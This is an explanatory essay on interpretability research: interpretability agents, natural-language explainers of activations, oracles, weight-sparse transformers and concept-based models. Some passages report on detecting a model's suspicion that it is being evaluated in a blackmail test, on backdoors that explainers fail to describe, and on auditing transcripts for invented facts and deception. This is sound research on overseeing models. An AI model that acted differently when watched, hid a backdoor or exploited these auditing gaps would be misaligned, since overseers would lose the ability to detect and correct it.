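An explainer of this kind reports on whatever activation someone gives it, while an AI agent can also choose the experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.1 the parts of six circuits that people had already analysed, including the one GPT-2 uses to pick a name, and asked it to find out what each part does. The agent proposed hypotheses, swapped activations, checked where attention heads attend, and revised its account, making about 14 tool calls per part.

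Claude's explanations often matched the published ones, though not consistently. It did about as well when it received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanation in one go, so choosing its own experiments helped little. It had also memorised at least one of the published analyses and could guess others from superficial cues.

The published answers were also not always right. Researchers had labelled one attention head as attending to the previous word. When the agent failed to confirm this, Haklay's team checked 150 other texts and found that the previous word got the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that disagrees with the experts may therefore be right but would lose points on a test that rewards agreement. The team proposes testing instead whether parts with the same description can replace one another in the network.

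Agents have been more productive where an experiment can settle the question. The finding about "max" and "min" came from a system in which one model looks for surprising behaviour and an agent then runs 5 to 15 edited prompts to isolate the cause. The system produced thousands of explanations, at $1 to $2 each with a leading model, but they explain behaviour and not the mechanism behind it. AI also did much of the work on one entry to ARC's estimation contest, where a program could grade every attempt. An agent did worse at improving the interpretability tools themselves. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues left Claude Fable 5 running overnight to find better prompts and settings for the tools, and it found none that helped.

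### Who understands a machine's explanation

ARC would accept unreadable explanations as long as they yield accurate estimates, whereas automated explainers produce readable text that may be wrong. If understanding a model means being able to predict and control it, a person with a good enough explainer would understand it. They would be like a chess player who can beat a grandmaster with a computer's help, but couldn't say why a move is good and wouldn't notice a bad one.

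The investigation of the Russian replies went better. The NLA's descriptions only suggested an explanation, which the faulty training data independently confirmed. The researchers then understood why the model behaved as it did without having to trust the NLA. But their explanation was about the training, and they learned very little about how the network switches languages.

How a person can check a claim depends on what it is about. They can compare a claim about the text with the text itself, and they can test whether a phrase caused a behaviour by removing it and running the model again. A claim about an internal state is harder to check, and needs an experiment like the one with the mouse or agreement with a quite different method. To test whether NLAs detect a model's suspicion that it is being evaluated, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made prompts more realistic, which should reduce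 that suspicion. Signs of suspicion in the NLA descriptions tended to become rarer. This supports using the descriptions to tell whether suspicion rises or falls, but not to measure how much there is. In their blackmail test, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model expressed it openly, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 words of each long response.

Asking repeatedly also helps. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle about the secret word ten times. Its single answers were right 46.6% of the time. At least eight answers agreed in only 19.4% of cases, but in those cases 94.3% were right. Out of 1,000 cases, keeping only these would preserve 183 correct answers and discard nearly 300. This method works when errors vary from one attempt to the next, so it would not catch the oracle that gave 10 as the answer to every sum.

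A model may also compute things that no explainer can put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which a model may be unable to describe even though other methods can detect it. Someone relying on the descriptions would not notice that the backdoor was missing from them.

### Forcing most weights to zero

All these methods leave the model unchanged. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues for changing the model so that its activations are easier to decode. Others have gone further and changed how the network computes.

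In November 2025 OpenAI published the most thorough attempt to train a readable network, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues' *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. In an ordinary transformer nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron is connected to thousands of others. The team trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 stayed nonzero. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily spread a concept over many places, which discourages superposition.

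The team then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right mark to close a quotation, and removed the parts of each model that a task did not need. It compared a sparse model with an ordinary one that was equally good at predicting code. At any level of performance on the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

One of these circuits uses nine connections to close quotations. An early layer has a neuron that is active on any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark. The model still did the task when the team froze everything outside the circuit at its average, but performance collapsed when the team removed only the circuit.

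A circuit for closing lists shows what such an account is good for. The model has to write one bracket at the end of a simple list and two at the end of a list within a list. It does this by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and checking whether the average is high. Suppose the signal is 1 at an open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15:

| Text | Open brackets | Length in tokens | Average | Brackets the model writes |
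|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One, correctly |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two, correctly |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One, wrongly |
| Simple list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two, wrongly |

The researchers used the circuit to predict both kinds of error and then produced them. The error with long lists occurred even in the complete model. Few results in interpretability meet Sharkey's standard so directly. Someone who had tested the model only on short lists would have had no reason to expect either error.

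These are favourable cases. The team chose three circuits that looked simple and worked each one out by hand in about a day. It always had a task in mind, so it knew where to look. The main parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough that someone might trace them without knowing the task. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283, and further parts that the team left out have another 1,217. The explanations also haven't been tested with full causal scrubbing.

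Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, partly because today's chips are built to multiply full matrices. A model that costs $10 million to train would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion in sparse form.

OpenAI therefore tried to use a sparse model as a guide to an ordinary one. The researchers trained the sparse model alongside a small ordinary model, with "bridges" at every layer that translate each model's activations into the other's. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and sent the change across a bridge. The ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. A similar experiment with the colon at the end of a line of code had a weaker effect. So the two models represent at least some things in corresponding ways, though the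 ordinary one had just four layers and the team calls the results preliminary.

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) takes a related approach, in which units are sparse from the start and a person can edit them directly in the weights.

### Models built around named concepts

The start-up Guide Labs gives its model a vocabulary instead of thinning out its connections. Its chief executive, Julius Adebayo, argues that methods applied after training are bound to disappoint, because ordinary training doesn't make a model organise its knowledge the way those methods assume. His essay *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024; revised March 2026) presents the company's alternative, Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model whose weights anyone can download.

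Steerling is designed to split every prediction into contributions from about 33,000 concepts that the company named in advance, about 100,000 concepts learned during training, and a remainder. If the score for the next word is 5, a user might see that 2 points came from "tenancy law", 1 from "formal style" and 2 from the remainder. The user can switch off a concept by removing its contribution.

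The claims about how well this works come from the company itself. Adebayo writes that Steerling, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, performs comparably to models trained on 1.5 to 7 times as much data. He also reports that suppressing certain concepts cut harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, a bigger improvement than training on 10,000 corrective examples. This second result measures control over the model's outputs, more than a quarter of which were still harmful.

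The design ensures that the contributions add up to the prediction, which no SAE can guarantee for an ordinary model. But a concept's name may not cover everything the concept does. Like the neurons that fire on French text, a concept labelled "tenancy law" could carry extra information in its exact values. The names also come from an automated system that labels training text, so they are only as accurate as its labels. Most of the 100,000 other concepts still need interpreting, and the remainder has no name. A list of the concepts that contributed to a word also does not show how the model arrived at those concepts.

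### Prospects at frontier scale

Anthropic already runs NLAs on its own frontier models, but automated explainers are limited by compute and reliability. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing one layer's activations throughout a 100,000-token conversation would take 50 million tokens. Anthropic's researchers consider it impractical to cover every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried describing the average of neighbouring tokens' activations instead. This made it easier to catch a model inventing facts, as long as the invented passage filled the averaged window, but harder to find a secret word that appears in only one or two places. An auditor looking for a brief lapse in a long transcript would therefore have to guess which tokens to examine.

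More computing power would reduce the cost, but longer training has so far not made the descriptions more accurate. Better models may bring better explainers, and the oracles of 2026 improve on those of 2025. Nobody knows whether explainers are improving faster than models are becoming harder to explain, because nobody has measured both on the same scale.

Models trained to be readable come with better explanations than automated explainers provide, but they are far less capable than the leading models. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones, and have had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Steerling is much bigger and, if the company's figures hold up, much more efficient, so it is the better candidate for scaling up. It is still small by current standards, and its explanations are shallower than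 the circuits found in OpenAI's sparse models. A company would also have to accept some loss of performance to get these explanations, which is hard to do in a close race where models improve within months.

OpenAI's researchers have two more modest plans. The first is to build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020, and look for patterns that recur in larger models. They concede that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", in which case the patterns would not carry over. The second is to bridge a sparse model to a frontier model on one narrow subject, such as deception. That would save most of the cost, but the researchers would first need a collection of texts in which the frontier model deceives or comes close to it.
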